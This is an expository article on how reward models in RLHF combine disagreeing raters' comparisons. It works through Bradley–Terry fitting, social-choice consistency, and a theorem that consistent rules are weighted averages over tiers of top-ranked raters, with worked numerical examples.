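# Consistent aggregation of rater preferences in reward modelling, and what it implies for rater priority

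## How many raters' comparisons become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. People called raters compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response one number, its reward, and the language model then trains to produce responses with high rewards. Raters often disagree, but each response gets only one reward, so this process combines many people's preferences into one. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, proposes conditions that any method of combining preferences should meet. One is consistency, which requires that if the comparisons from two separate groups of raters each lead to ranking one response above another, the two groups' comparisons together lead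 to that ranking too. This condition sharply limits how much say each rater can have.

RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model receives after pretraining on internet text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training covers the rest, largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Disagreement between raters matters most there because no answer key can settle it.

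### One prompt, ten raters

Suppose a user asks whether it is rude to decline a wedding invitation without giving a reason. The developer samples two responses from the model. Response *a* says in two lines that a short, warm refusal is enough. Response *b* argues at greater length for giving a reason, since relatives may take it badly if none is given. Ten raters read both, and seven prefer *a*.

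Actual collection is larger and patchier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the standard recipe. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and showed them between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The reward-model dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high for such a complex task. Two screened, trained raters still gave opposite answers more than a quarter of the time.

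The reward model is usually trained on triples of a prompt *x*, the winning response *y*⁺ and the losing response *y*⁻, with nothing to identify the rater. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that an anonymous identifier would be easy to keep, since whoever collects the data already has that information.

### Fitting the reward

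To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(*a* preferred to *b* | *x*) = σ(r(*x*, *a*) − r(*x*, *b*)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equivalently, the reward difference equals the log-odds of preferring *a*. Lambert derives the formula from an older version in which each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives the formula above.

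Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Pooling means putting all raters' comparisons in one dataset and fitting one reward model to it, by minimising the negative log-likelihood

L(r) = − Σ ln σ(r(*x*, *y*⁺) − r(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where the sum runs over every triple. For the wedding prompt, let d stand for r(*x*, *a*) − r(*x*, *b*). Seven triples have *a* as the winner and three have *b*, so

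L(d) = −7 ln σ(d) − 3 ln σ(−d).

The derivative of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of ln σ(−d) is −σ(d), so L′(d) = −7(1 − σ(d)) + 3σ(d) = 10σ(d) − 7. This is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, which means d = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Since L′ rises with d, this point is a minimum. A five–five split would give a gap of 0, and a nine–one split would give a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If all ten raters preferred *a*, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

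This arithmetic is exact only if each response's reward can take any value. A real reward model is a neural network with shared parameters, so raters' choices on other prompts also affect the reward gap on this one. Real choices also don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. When they don't, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the fitted model is the nearest approximation the formula allows, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. The choice of which pairs to show raters therefore affects the result.

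The comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the ten votes as well as 100.85 and 100. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes none of the predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, gives the short proof. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that responses written by their raters averaged zero, which is a convention rather than a measurement. If a response about weddings scores higher than a response about tax law, the comparisons alone give no reason to think it is better.

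### What training does with a gap of 0.85

The language model next trains to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from their starting values. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to this penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward.

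Dividing that expression for *a* by the same expression for *b* shows that the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e^(βd), and any constant added to both rewards cancels. If the old model produced *a* and *b* equally often, then with β = 1 the new one produces them in the ratio 7 to 3, matching the raters. With β = 5 the ratio is (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1. The response that three raters preferred has almost disappeared from the model's output, though nobody decided that it should. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

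### Pooling is already a rule

An aggregation rule is a function that gives every finite group of raters one collective reward function. Pooling is an aggregation rule because minimising the loss on any group's collected comparisons produces a reward. This is easy to miss because the loss has no symbol for a rater. Barreto and colleagues call it "agnostic to users" and compare it to imagining a single person who holds the population's average preference.

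*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) models each rater i as having a private utility for each response and preferring *a* to *b* with some probability p_i. If every rater contributes equally, the loss depends on the raters only through the average of the p_i. Ten people who each choose *a* with probability 0.7 therefore produce, on average, the same fit as seven people who always choose *a* and three who always choose *b*. The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases, even though the first group is mildly unsure and the second is split.

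Pooling gives raters equal weight only if they make equal numbers of comparisons. If rater i makes n_i of the N comparisons between *a* and *b*, and prefers *a* with probability p_i, the expected share of wins for *a* is the sum of (n_i/N) × p_i. A rater who makes half the comparisons therefore has half the weight. These weights come from shift schedules, not from any view about whose judgement is better.

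Developers can also aggregate comparisons before computing the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner alone. The seven–three split then enters the data as a plain win for *a*, just as a ten–nil split would. This changes the collective preference even though the loss function stays the same. Even without that step, pooling with unlimited data and unrestricted rewards orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the total number of pairwise comparisons they win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes this kind of reward learning as a possible hidden social welfare function, the economists' term for a rule that turns individual preferences into a social one. The survey finds the same problem in direct preference optimization, a popular method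 that skips the separate reward model.

### Voters or instruments

Whether a seven–three split is a good reason to favour *a* depends on why the three raters disagreed. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things, and the vote is meant to find a compromise. In the second, some options are better than others, and the vote is meant to infer which ones from voters' noisy estimates. Both views apply to raters, who can disagree because they have different values or because they make errors in estimating the same quantity.

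These readings lead to very different conclusions. If the ten raters are independent instruments that each pick the better response 70% of the time, a seven-to-three vote for *a* is strong evidence that *a* is better. The probability of the observed votes is proportional to 0.7^7 × 0.3^3 if *a* is better and to 0.3^7 × 0.7^3 if *b* is better. The ratio is (7/3)^4, so the votes favour *a* by about 30 to 1. With a hundred raters split seventy to thirty, the ratio is (7/3)^40, which leaves almost no doubt. But if the raters are voters, adding more of them doesn't make the dissent irrelevant, because thirty people in a hundred still want *b*. Barreto and colleagues give the sharpest case, a 51–49 split on a subjective question. A model that always gives the majority's answer displeases 49% of users every time, and one that samples answers in proportion to the votes displeases everyone about half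 the time.

The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 on either reading, so the fit cannot distinguish them, and other evidence is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data the model had seen. The small drop is consistent with the instrument reading, but it is equally consistent with the raters being alike because they had all passed the same screening test. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares less similar pools, using 10,461 comparisons labelled by both crowdworkers and screened experts. The two pools disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked six language models in the same order. The disagreement matters more for a reward model because it trains on individual comparisons.

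Some disagreement fits neither reading. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement is mostly random error only when raters understand the criterion alike, hold stable views, and use an interface that captures them accurately. Otherwise, a rater may invent a preference on the spot, or one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. The choice of which raters to count also changes the result. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

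They also need a justification, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. If raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers may overrule them at will. If raters supply evidence about a fact, those with relevant expertise should come first, and a developer may exclude the rest. If raters have authority as representatives of the public, the sample should be random or representative, and a designer who disagrees with the result still has reason to follow it. Coyne recommends choosing between these roles separately for each dimension, so different people may judge whether a medical claim is correct and whether a response is offensive.

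### How this differs from an election

Results about voting do not automatically transfer to reward models. In a textbook election, a fixed set of voters ranks a short, fixed list of candidates to choose a winner. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts this with preference modelling, where the options are all possible pairs of prompt and response. Each rater sees a tiny sample of these pairs, and only a few raters see any given response. The reward model must also score responses that no one has seen.

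Unlike a voter's complete ballot, a rater's full reward function is never observed, so anyone who wants to average raters' rewards must first estimate each function from scattered comparisons. Because the model extrapolates, a rater's choice about wedding invitations can also alter rewards for prompts that rater never saw. Dai and Fleisig assume that all prompt–response pairs are comparable with one another. Comparisons within prompts do not establish this, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. Claims about collective rankings are therefore better supported when they stay within one prompt.

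### The requirement and the question

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on raters in Canada and another on raters in Kenya, and both rank *a* at least as high as *b*. Weak consistency requires that a third model, trained on all the raters, also rank *a* at least as high as *b*. Ranking *b* higher would be hard to justify to either group. Strict consistency adds that if either of the first two models ranks *a* strictly above *b*, the combined model must do so too.

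The instrument reading provides a further argument for consistency. If votes are independent and equally noisy, the probability of two groups' combined votes is the product of their separate probabilities, so an outcome that best explains each group's votes also best explains the combined votes. Conitzer and Sandholm use this to show that a rule cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator if it gives two groups the same outcome but gives their union a different one. Their lemma applies to a whole outcome, such as a winner or a complete ranking, and does not cover single pairs within rankings that otherwise differ. It also assumes that all voters are equally accurate, so it does not settle how experts' votes should count.

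Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, state the requirement for pairs of groups and allow raters to be unequal. One rule that meets it gives each rater a fixed weight and averages their rewards. Another puts the raters in strict order and adopts the reward of the highest-ranked rater present. The second rule is consistent because the highest-ranked rater in a combined group is also the highest-ranked in one of the two smaller groups, so the combined group inherits that group's ranking of responses. But under this rule a single rater could overrule the other nine on the wedding prompt. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that, under conditions on how varied the raters' rewards are, every consistent rule is a weighted average over the highest-ranked raters present. Under those conditions, a developer who wants consistency must choose a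 rule of this form, which can let higher-ranked raters override lower-ranked ones completely.

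## The theorem: a weighted average over the top-ranked raters

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi derive a rule for averaging numerical rewards from a consistency condition on rankings. They treat each rater's rewards as a point in space. If a combined group must respect every preference its two parts share, its point has to lie on the line segment between the two parts' points. A group can be split in two in many ways, and under the right conditions only fixed weights satisfy this requirement for every split.

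### Putting raters on one scale

If we add two responses to the wedding prompt, one that insults the couple and one that is tactful and complete, every rater will prefer the tactful one. This meets Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's condition of minimal agreement, which requires at least one pair of options that all raters strictly rank the same way. A developer can then put the raters on a common scale by setting everyone's reward to 0 for the insulting response and 1 for the tactful one.

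The short reply *a* and the longer reply *b* remain in dispute. Three raters, named x, y and z, value them as follows:

| Rater | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| z | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each rater is now a point in a plane. The numbers carry more information than a ranking. For example, x values *a* at 0.2, which means x is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and a gamble that yields the tactful response with probability 0.2 and the insulting one with probability 0.8. Economists call such gambles lotteries. The part of the theory that starts from preferences assumes that every rater, and every group, ranks lotteries by expected reward, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s.

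A language model that samples its responses is a lottery over responses, and reinforcement learning favours models with a high expected reward. But raters normally compare single responses, so a developer has to infer values such as 0.2 by assuming something like the Bradley–Terry model.

### From agreement between groups to averaging

Write f(A) for the rewards that an aggregation rule f gives to a group A. The weighted averaging requirement is that for any two groups A and B with no member in common,

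f(A ∪ B) = λ f(A) + (1 − λ) f(B)

for some λ from 0 to 1. The value of λ may differ from one pair of groups to the next. The strict form excludes 0 and 1, so that both groups always have some influence. Theorem 5 in the paper establishes that, given minimal agreement, strict consistency is equivalent to the strict form. Weak consistency corresponds in the same way to the ordinary form.

An example with one disputed response, *a*, shows why the theorem requires averaging. Suppose everyone values a tactful response at 1 and an insult at 0, while group A values *a* at 0.5, group B values it at 0.2, and the combined group values it at 0.9. All of them rank the tactful response first, *a* second and the insult last, so comparisons of single responses reveal no conflict. But a lottery that gives the tactful response with probability 0.7 and the insult otherwise is worth 0.7 to everyone. Groups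 A and B both prefer this lottery to *a*, yet the combined group prefers *a*. A similar lottery reveals a conflict for any combined value outside the range from 0.2 to 0.5.

With several disputed responses, the argument needs a result about vectors called Farkas's lemma. Let u_A be the list of group A's rewards, with the insulting response at 0. Group A's preference between two lotteries p and q depends on the sign of u_A · (p − q), the difference in expected reward. The lemma leaves two possibilities for the combined group's rewards u_AB:

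- u_AB = α u_A + β u_B, where neither α nor β is negative; or
- there is a direction d such that u_A · d ≥ 0 and u_B · d ≥ 0, but u_AB · d < 0.

Consistency rules out the second possibility. If a lottery q gives every response some chance, shifting its probabilities slightly in the direction d produces another lottery p. Both groups rank p at least as high as q, but the combined group ranks p lower.

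That leaves u_AB = α u_A + β u_B. Both groups give the tactful response a reward of 1, so the combination gives it α + β. Dividing by α + β restores the common scale and gives a weighted average with λ = α/(α + β). The division fails only if α and β are both zero, which would make the combined group indifferent between all responses. Strict consistency rules this out, because everyone prefers the tactful response. Under weak consistency, ruling it out requires a separate assumption.

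Strict consistency also requires both shares to be positive. If β were zero and the two groups' rewards differed, A would be indifferent between some pair of lotteries while B strictly preferred one of them. The combined group would then be indifferent too, which strict consistency forbids. Conversely, averaging guarantees consistency because if both groups' expected-reward differences are at least zero, so is their weighted average.

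The lotteries are essential because a developer who required consistency only for single responses would have no reason to reject the value of 0.9, and many more rules would meet that requirement.

### One tier of raters

So far λ could change arbitrarily from one pair of groups to another. Theorem 1 removes that freedom. It needs a condition called richness, which holds when the outputs do not all lie on one line. A rich aggregation rule satisfies the strict weighted averaging requirement if and only if every rater i has a positive weight w(i) such that, for every group A,

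f(A) = Σ w(i) f(i) / Σ w(i),

where both sums run over the members of A. The weights are unique except that multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes nothing.

With weights of 1, 1 and 2 for x, y and z, the group values *a* at (0.2 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.7 and *b* at (0.8 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.7. If z leaves, x and y together value both responses at 0.5.

If one member of the group is drawn at random with probability proportional to weight, the collective reward is the expected value of that member's reward. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove a matching result about beliefs. A rich rule that turns sets of signals into probabilities satisfies the strict requirement exactly when it agrees with Bayesian updating from some prior, where the weights are the signals' prior probabilities.

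These weights depend on the unit that the developer chose, so they are not votes, and saying that two raters "count equally" means nothing until the unit is specified. Suppose the developer had set *a*, rather than the tactful response, to 1. This is allowed because all three raters prefer *a* to the insult. The change divides x's rewards by 0.2, y's by 0.8 and z's by 0.9. To keep every group's ranking of lotteries the same, the weights must change from 1, 1 and 2 to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8. Raters x and y had equal weights before, but now y has four times the weight of x.

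### Why a rater's weight cannot depend on the company

Pareto optimality alone does not determine the weights. If every rater prefers one response to another, any positive weights will respect that preference, even weights that change with the group's membership. Rater x could count as much as y when z is present, and three times as much as y when a fourth rater replaces z. A companion paper, *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021), uses such a case to show that consistency is the stronger condition. Consistency requires the ratio of x's weight to y's to be the same in both groups.

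Elementary geometry shows why. Draw the triangle whose corners are f(x), f(y) and f(z), and mark each pair's joint output on the side between them. The group of all three splits in three ways:

- x against y and z, so the joint output lies on the line from f(x) to f(y, z);
- y against x and z, so it lies on the line from f(y) to f(x, z);
- z against x and y, so it lies on the line from f(z) to f(x, y).

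The three lines must meet at a single point. Ceva's theorem gives the condition for this. Each marked point divides its side of the triangle into two lengths, and the three ratios of those lengths, taken in order around the triangle, must multiply to 1.

The lengths translate directly into weights. If x has share λ in the output f(x, y), that point lies at a fraction 1 − λ of the way from f(x) to f(y). The distance from f(x) divided by the distance to f(y) is therefore (1 − λ)/λ, which is y's share divided by x's. Let r(x, y) stand for x's share divided by y's when the two are alone together. Ceva's condition becomes

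r(x, y) × r(y, z) × r(z, x) = 1.

Let w(z) = 1, w(x) = r(x, z) and w(y) = r(y, z). These weights give the right ratio for the pairs that include z. For the remaining pair, w(x)/w(y) = r(x, z)/r(y, z), which equals r(x, y) by the condition. One weight per rater therefore gives the right ratio for all three pairs.

In the worked example the ratios are 1, 1/2 and 2, and their product is 1. Suppose the developer decides that y should count as much as z when those two are alone, and leaves the other pairs unchanged. The product becomes 2, and no output for the whole group is consistent. For instance, suppose the group's output stays at (0.7, 0.7). Raters y and z together now value *a* at 0.85 and *b* at 0.55. Consider a lottery that yields *a* with probability 5/18 and *b* with probability 13/18. Rater x values it at (5 × 0.2 + 13 × 0.8)/18 ≈ 0.633, y and z jointly value it at (5 × 0.85 + 13 ×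 0.55)/18 ≈ 0.633, and all three together value it at 0.7. Rater x would therefore prefer a 65% chance of the tactful response to the lottery, and so would y and z jointly, but the three together would choose the lottery.

The proof of Theorem 1 extends this to groups of any size. It gives one rater a weight of 1 and derives the other weights from the outputs of pairs. Then it adds members one at a time, finding each larger group's output at the point where two lines cross. If all the members of a group lie on one line, the proof adds a rater who does not, finds the enlarged group's output, and uses it to work out the original group's. In the companion paper's example, once each rater's own rewards are known, a chain of pairs (x with y, y with z, z with a fourth rater) determines the outputs of the larger groups. Ten raters can form 1,023 groups, and the joint outputs of nine linked pairs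 determine the outputs of all of them, provided the two raters in each pair have different rewards.

An input's weight can still decline with age. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi attach dates to the inputs and require that shifting all the dates by the same amount leave the output unchanged. Under the strict requirement and richness, an input that is t periods old must then have weight w × q^t for some fixed q. If q is 0.5 and the periods are years, a two-year-old judgement counts a quarter as much as it would if it were new.

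### When all the raters lie on one line

The triangle argument needs a triangle. Suppose three other raters, p, q and r, agree about everything except *a*, which they value at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Let the joint values be:

| Group | Value of *a* | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.35 | equal |
| q and r | 0.65 | equal |
| p and r | 0.68 | r has four times p's |
| p, q and r | 0.60 | |

Every split passes the strict test, since 0.60 lies between 0.2 and 0.65, between 0.5 and 0.68, and between 0.8 and 0.35. But no fixed weights exist, because p would have to equal q, q would have to equal r, and r would have to be four times p. On a line, the three segments overlap in an interval and do not have to cross at a point, so Ceva's condition no longer applies. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also use a counterexample, their Example 3, to show that Theorem 1 fails without richness.

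Richness requires at least four options. With k options, setting one reward to 0 and another to 1 leaves k − 2 values free, and the points all lie on one line unless at least two values are free. The two responses to the original wedding prompt are too few, but the four in the worked example are just enough. Reward models can score an unlimited number of responses, so having too few options is rarely the obstacle.

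The theorem does not cover raters who agree about how helpful and how harmless each response is and differ only in how they trade one against the other, however many such raters there are. Rater i's reward is then (1 − t_i) × helpfulness + t_i × harmlessness, so all the raters lie on one line. Rescaling the rewards to a common unit still leaves them on a line, because each is still a combination of the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and those combinations form a line once one value is fixed at 1. Richness requires some disagreement along a further dimension, such as whether long answers are better than short ones.

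The theorem requires only a tiny amount of such disagreement. If q values *b* at 0.501 while p and r value it at 0.5, the three form a very thin triangle and the theorem applies. But with suitable values for *b*, the outputs in the table would then come within a thousandth of satisfying the strict requirement. Any rule learned from data will be only approximately consistent, so it could treat these raters' weights almost as freely as before. How much the theorem constrains a rule in practice depends on how far raters' disagreements spread beyond one dimension.

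### Several tiers

The ordinary weighted averaging requirement lets λ be 0 or 1, so one group can override another completely. Theorem 2 describes the rules that result. It ranks the raters, with ties allowed, and raters who tie form a tier. Let M(A) be the members of group A who belong to the highest tier present in it. Then

f(A) = Σ w(i) f(i) / Σ w(i),

where both sums now run over M(A) only. The ranking is unique. The weights are unique up to a common multiple within each tier, and comparing weights across tiers means nothing.

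If z alone is in a higher tier than x and y, the group of three values the disputed responses at (0.9, 0.9), as z does. Adding a thousand raters to the lower tier would not change the result. When z is absent, the weights of x and y determine the group's values, which are 0.5 for both responses. In terms of the random draw, a lower-tier rater cannot be picked while anyone from a higher tier is present.

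Theorem 2 assumes strong richness, a stricter condition than richness. Two raters share influence if their joint output differs from each of their separate outputs. Strong richness requires that every rater share influence with others whose rewards, together with that rater's, do not all lie on one line. Every tier must therefore contain at least three raters. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's example of a strict order has one rater in each tier, so it does not meet this condition, and neither does the example with z alone at the top. Both rules still satisfy weighted averaging, because any rule of the tiered form does. But the theorem does not establish that every consistent rule with such small tiers must take that form.

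A rich rule can satisfy weighted averaging and still have no fixed weights in its lower tier. In one example, a new rater s ranks above p, q and r, has rewards that lie off their line, and determines the output whenever present. When s is absent, the rule uses the joint values from the table above. The outputs no longer all lie on one line, so the rule is rich, and every split satisfies weighted averaging, but the lower tier of p, q and r still has no fixed weights.

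Raters on a line can override one another in a cycle. Suppose p, q and r value *a* at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the three together value it at 0.5. Let p override q, q override r, and r override p. Each way of splitting one rater from the other two limits the group's value. It must lie from 0.2 to 0.8 when r is split off, from 0.2 to 0.5 when p is, and from 0.5 to 0.8 when q is. The value 0.5 meets all three conditions.

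Three raters whose points do not lie on one line cannot override each other in a cycle. If x overrides y, y overrides z, and z overrides x, the three splits place the joint output on three different sides of the triangle, which have no point in common. The table below applies the same test to every possible pattern, treating patterns that differ only in the raters' names as one. X, Y and Z are the raters' own points, and XY, YZ and XZ are the joint outputs of pairs that share influence.

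| Pattern | Split off z | Split off x | Split off y | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs share | XY to Z | YZ to X | XZ to Y | where the lines meet |
| x overrides y and z, who share | X to Z | YZ to X | X to Y | X |
| x and y share, and both override z | XY to Z | Y to X | X to Y | XY |
| x overrides y and z, and y overrides z | X to Z | Y to X | X to Y | X |
| x overrides y, y overrides z, z overrides x | X to Z | Y to X | Z to Y | none |
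| x overrides y, and both share with z | X to Z | YZ to X | XZ to Y | none |
| x overrides y, y overrides z, x and z share | X to Z | Y to X | XZ to Y | none |

In the last two rows, the first two segments meet only at the corner X, and the segment from XZ to Y misses it. Every remaining pattern is a ranking with ties, and its output matches the tiered formula. The formula therefore holds for three raters with sufficiently varied rewards, even without strong richness. Strong richness becomes necessary when a larger set contains raters who lie on one line.

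The general proof is similar. It ranks x at least as high as y when their joint output differs from y's own, and uses triangles to show that the ranking has no cycles. It then shows that removing lower-ranked members never changes a group's output, and applies Theorem 1 within each tier. Requiring similar raters to be treated similarly can eliminate the tiers.

### When the raters' preferences change

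Theorems 1 and 2 take each rater's rewards as given. In practice a developer chooses an aggregation rule before seeing the ratings, so the rule has to handle whatever preferences the raters have. Theorem 6 covers this case under strict consistency, which leaves a single tier. It assumes that aggregating one rater's preferences returns them unchanged, that every rater prefers one fixed option to another, and that the whole set of raters does not lie on one line. Under these conditions the collective reward is again a weighted average. The weight w(i, R_i) may depend on rater i's identity and preferences R_i, but not on anyone else's preferences. The theorem's statement requires at least four raters, although two steps of the printed proof assume five.

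Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe two policies, one that Theorem 6 allows and one that it excludes. A planner might give little weight to people who prefer *a* to *b*, on the ground that this shows bad taste. Börgers and Choo call this a form of paternalism. Theorem 6 allows it because the weight depends only on the person's own preferences. A planner might instead give extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, to protect minorities. Theorem 6 excludes this because how unusual someone is depends on other people's preferences. A developer could still give more weight to raters from a particular community, since the weight may depend on a rater's identity, but could not give raters more weight because they disagree with the others.

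If we add anonymity, the condition that swapping raters' names changes nothing, weights no longer depend on identity, so two raters with the same preferences have the same weight. Many rules are still possible, including relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adds them up. On the scale used here, this means dividing each rater's rewards by the difference between their highest and lowest rewards. A rater who valued *a* at 3, with the insult still lowest at 0, would have a weight of 1/3. Raters x, y and z all have a range of 1, so they would have equal weights, and the group would value *a* and *b* at about 0.63 each. Singling out this rule requires a further condition about redundant options, which does not follow from consistency.

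Arrow's impossibility theorem does not exclude such a rule. Arrow required the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition that Börgers and Choo note relative utilitarianism violates. Theorem 6 does not impose this condition, and it considers only preferences that agree about one pair.

### Where the requirement came from

John Harsanyi proved the best-known precursor of these results in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Some weights may be negative unless a Pareto condition is added. Harsanyi's theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, so the weights for one set need not be related to those for another. As Börgers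 and Choo point out, the theorem permits both paternalism and minority protection.

The missing condition concerns groups. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced it in 1982 as extended Pareto, which is the same requirement as strict consistency. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, applied it to societies whose preferences can change, and argued that it makes each person's weight depend only on that person's preferences. Dhillon's theorem required at least four options and four individuals, and it excluded cases in which the individuals' utilities span only two dimensions, which is when the rescaled points lie on one line.

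Dhillon published a version of this work in 1998, but Börgers and Choo (2017) showed in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)* that part of the main theorem fails. In their other 2017 paper, they wrote that both the statement and the proof contained errors, and that they did not know whether either could be repaired. They derived relative utilitarianism another way, by assuming directly that the trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. Their construction needs more than six times as many options as people. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi present Theorem 6 as a correction of Dhillon's result, made possible by allowing only preferences that satisfy minimal agreement.

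A second line of work behind the theorem concerns evidence, and it fits the view of raters as instruments. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied how a person should rank options in the light of past cases. Their combination axiom, published in 2003, requires that if two databases each support the same option over another, the merged database does too. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) used a similar axiom to prove a theorem about averages. Their example is a physician who estimates how a treatment will turn out from records of earlier patients. If the estimate from two merged databases always lies strictly between the estimates from each, and the order of the records is irrelevant, the physician must be taking a weighted average over past cases. They interpret the weights as the similarity of each past patient to the current one.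 This theorem also requires that the estimates not all lie on one line, so it needs at least three possible outcomes. In a comment under the same title, Wang (2019) extended the result to cases that lead to identical estimates, which the original allowed but did not address.

The proof of Theorem 1 largely follows the one by Billot and colleagues. The main difference in the set-up is that their databases can contain the same case twice, whereas a group contains each rater only once. Billot and colleagues also warned that their axiom is implausible when the similarity weights are themselves learned from the data. The same concern applies to reward models when a developer estimates each rater's reliability from the comparisons that train the model, because merging two datasets then changes the weights as well as the evidence.

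Theorem 2 extends this tradition by adding tiers, which let one group override another. A companion paper followed within weeks, in December 2021, and applied the theorem to combining statistical models. Caltech's repository lists the original paper only as a submitted manuscript, in a record last updated in June 2023.

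## Rules that escape the theorem, and other meanings of consistency

Several ways of combining raters' preferences are consistent without being weighted averages. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's theorem does not cover them because each does not satisfy one of the theorem's other assumptions. The assumption that excludes the most rules is that a group ranks lotteries by expected reward, as its members do.

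### The worst-off rule

The worst-off rule values a response at whatever its least satisfied rater gives it. If rater x values the short reply *a* at 0.2 and the longer reply *b* at 0.8, and rater y values them at 0.8 and 0.2, the rule values each reply at 0.2. Each rater expects 0.5 from a language model that writes *a* half the time and *b* half the time, so the rule values the model at 0.5. No reward function can reproduce all three values, because if each reply has a reward of 0.2, the model's expected reward is also 0.2.

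The rule is still weakly consistent. Two groups together value a lottery at the lower of their separate values, so if each group values lottery p at least as highly as lottery q, the two together do too. The rule is not strictly consistent, because if group A values p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, while group B values both at 0.3, the two together value both at 0.3.

A rule can fix that failure without being an average. Suppose a group values a lottery at the sum of the square roots of its members' expected rewards. When two groups merge, their sums add, so the merged group keeps one group's strict preference unless the other group has the opposite preference. This makes the rule strictly consistent. But it also isn't linear in lotteries, because x and y together get √0.2 + √0.8 ≈ 1.34 from either reply and 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41 from the even mixture. Many other increasing functions could replace the square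 root. Without linearity, even strict consistency allows a range of rules between plain averaging and near-exclusive concern for the worst off.

The worst-off rule has to be applied to whole lotteries. Suppose a developer instead gives each reply the lowest reward it gets from any rater, and trains on those numbers. The even mixture of *a* and *b* then has an expected reward of 0.2. Training would favour a 30% chance of the tactful reply and a 70% chance of the insult over the even mixture, although x and y both prefer the even mixture.

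*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to the language model as a whole. It sorts raters into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly assigning each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, then retraining each group's reward model on its members' choices. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

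They tested this with raters simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The language model trained on it beat the original model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, those figures were 57.5% and 60.0%. But its reward models were trained on an evenly split pool of raters, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on an even split, which gave 56.0% and 52.0%. On that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF improved the minority's figure by 8 points instead of 14.9.

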